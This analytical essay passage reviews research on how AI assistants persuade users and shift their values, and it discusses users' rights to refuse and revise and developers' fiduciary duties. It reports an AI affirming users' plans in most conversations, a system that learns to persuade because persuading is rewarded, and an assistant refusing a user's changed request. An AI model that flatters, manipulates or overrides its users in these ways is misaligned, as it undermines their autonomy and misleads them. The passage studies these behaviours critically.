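Asking repeatedly for a decision can also cause trouble. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), an audit of an AI agent that helps people reflect, found that participants revised an earlier position in only 115 of 6,491 turns. When the agent asked for a decision, 15.3 per cent of the answers weren't decisions. After a second request, 55 per cent of those exchanges ended in a commitment. Some of these people may have needed to be asked twice, but others may have committed just to move on.

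Knowing someone's values probably makes them easier to persuade. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), 336 people discussed American defence spending with a chatbot that framed the same facts in either pacifist or fiscally conservative terms. Frames that matched people's values persuaded them, while mismatched frames tended to push them the other way. A system that has learned what the woman endorses could choose the frame that matches her values. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that people are more likely to trust a system aligned with their values, which gives it more power to change them.

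The evidence on what people do is more mixed. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes about either a personal problem with their health, career or relationships, or their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice. So did 59.5 per cent of the hobby group, which suggests that the first figure overstates the effect of personal advice. More than 60 per cent reported following even high-stakes advice. Over the longer term, the personal advice improved well-being no more than talking about hobbies did.

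In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants had a chance to win £97 in a lottery. After talking to GPT-5.5, another person or nobody, they decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. They rated the AI as much more convincing than the human advisers, but average donations did not differ statistically significantly (£25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after none).

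One reason may be that the AI mostly went along with people. It affirmed what they planned to do in 87 per cent of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47 per cent. When the researchers asked it directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times, but in conversations it suggested giving about £37 on average. Going along with people makes the AI less likely to lead them to a new view, but more likely to confirm a plan they should reconsider.

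AI can also change whom people want to talk to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 28-day study of 981 people in which daily conversations with an AI shifted people's preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal. Avoiding personalisation may not prevent such effects. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports that when 992 people received relationship advice from an AI over five days, how close they felt to it depended more on repeated use than on whether it knew anything about them. If the woman gradually comes to prefer talking to her assistant, she may stop endorsing the evenings with friends that were part of the decade she chose.

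None of these experiments measured whether people endorsed a whole life, and a preference about a whole life might be harder to shift than a view about a nepotistic manager. But the effect was lasting when a chatbot tried to persuade people and brief when it didn't. This is worrying because rewarding systems for endorsement could train them to persuade.

### The right to refuse and to revise

Even a system that never tries to change anyone can be paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people against their wishes for their own good. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides what she wants now, but if it always gives in, her original request achieves nothing.

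Restricting Alice is much easier to justify, because she asked for it, than enforcing what a system infers people would endorse. If an app made and enforced one choice between two lives for each of a million users, the 15 per cent error rate estimated from the life-story experiment would mean enforcing the wrong life on about 150,000 of them.

The strict version doesn't require this, because a system can obey a request without learning from it. When the woman asks for one more video, the app can play it without inferring that she prefers videos to the cello. It can still follow her endorsement when she doesn't ask, for instance by not autoplaying the next clip.

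She needs a right to refuse the system's help tonight and a separate right to revise what it is trying to help her do. If revisions take effect immediately, a craving at eleven o'clock can lead her to erase a plan she made carefully. A one-day delay, like the one on the time limits in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, avoids this and still leaves her in charge.

Alice's refusals are harder to delay, since she may have a good reason that the system doesn't know about. But if refusing is effortless, her plan won't help on the nights when she needs it most. People differ in how much help they want with this, so she could decide in advance how hard refusing should be. Any stricter commitment, such as her ban on fast food, could expire after a week unless she renews it, so that she doesn't bind herself for years.

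It also matters where people exercise these rights. If the woman has to explain to a persuasive assistant why she wants to revise her plan, it may talk her out of it, so an ordinary settings page would be safer. But she may still ask the assistant what she ought to want, and then she isn't really using her right to revise. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with AI, warns that people's value judgements can become distorted when they delegate them to an assistant.

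### What developers owe their users

These rights protect people only if the company behind the system respects them. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of assistants that people use over long periods are often fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretion over matters central to someone else's welfare and must act in that person's interests. Lange points out that developers control how an assistant behaves, and that users can't check this themselves and come to rely on the assistant. The relationship is fiduciary because the developer builds the assistant to present itself as acting for the user, which invites that reliance.

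On this view, developers owe users loyalty, care, good faith and candour. They can breach these duties without harming anyone. If a company trains an assistant partly to keep people subscribed, it has a conflict of loyalty even if every user is better off. It must eliminate or neutralise the conflict, or stop. The duties become more demanding as people disclose more and rely on the assistant for longer. They don't necessarily apply to models that people download and run themselves.

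This is a good answer to the case of a company that makes the woman content with videos because videos sell advertising. It less clearly answers the two-action example, in which the company had no conflicting interest and rewarded the system only for her endorsement. The system persuaded her because persuading was easier. Loyalty alone wouldn't rule this out, because the company could sincerely believe it was serving her.

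Fiduciary duties don't settle the dispute between Alice's two requests either. A duty to act in her interests doesn't specify which of her preferences define them. Some fiduciaries also have considerable power to overrule people. A trustee, for example, can sometimes refuse to hand over money that a beneficiary wants. A developer that called itself a trustee could use the duty of care to justify the interference that people object to. A doctor is a better model for an assistant, because doctors generally can't treat a competent adult who refuses.

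Care and candour are more useful against unintended persuasion. Lange's proposals include monitoring for harm across many users and disclosing important changes to a system. A company could extend this by testing whether its assistant changes what people endorse. It could randomly assign some willing users an assistant that helps with bookings and reminders but doesn't comment on how they should live. Suppose that after a year 70 per cent of them still endorse the life they originally chose, compared with 45 per cent of the rest. This would be good evidence that the assistant's comments had changed people's minds, even if every user sincerely approved of the result. The company would still have to find out whether the change was an improvement, and candour would require it to tell users about the effect.
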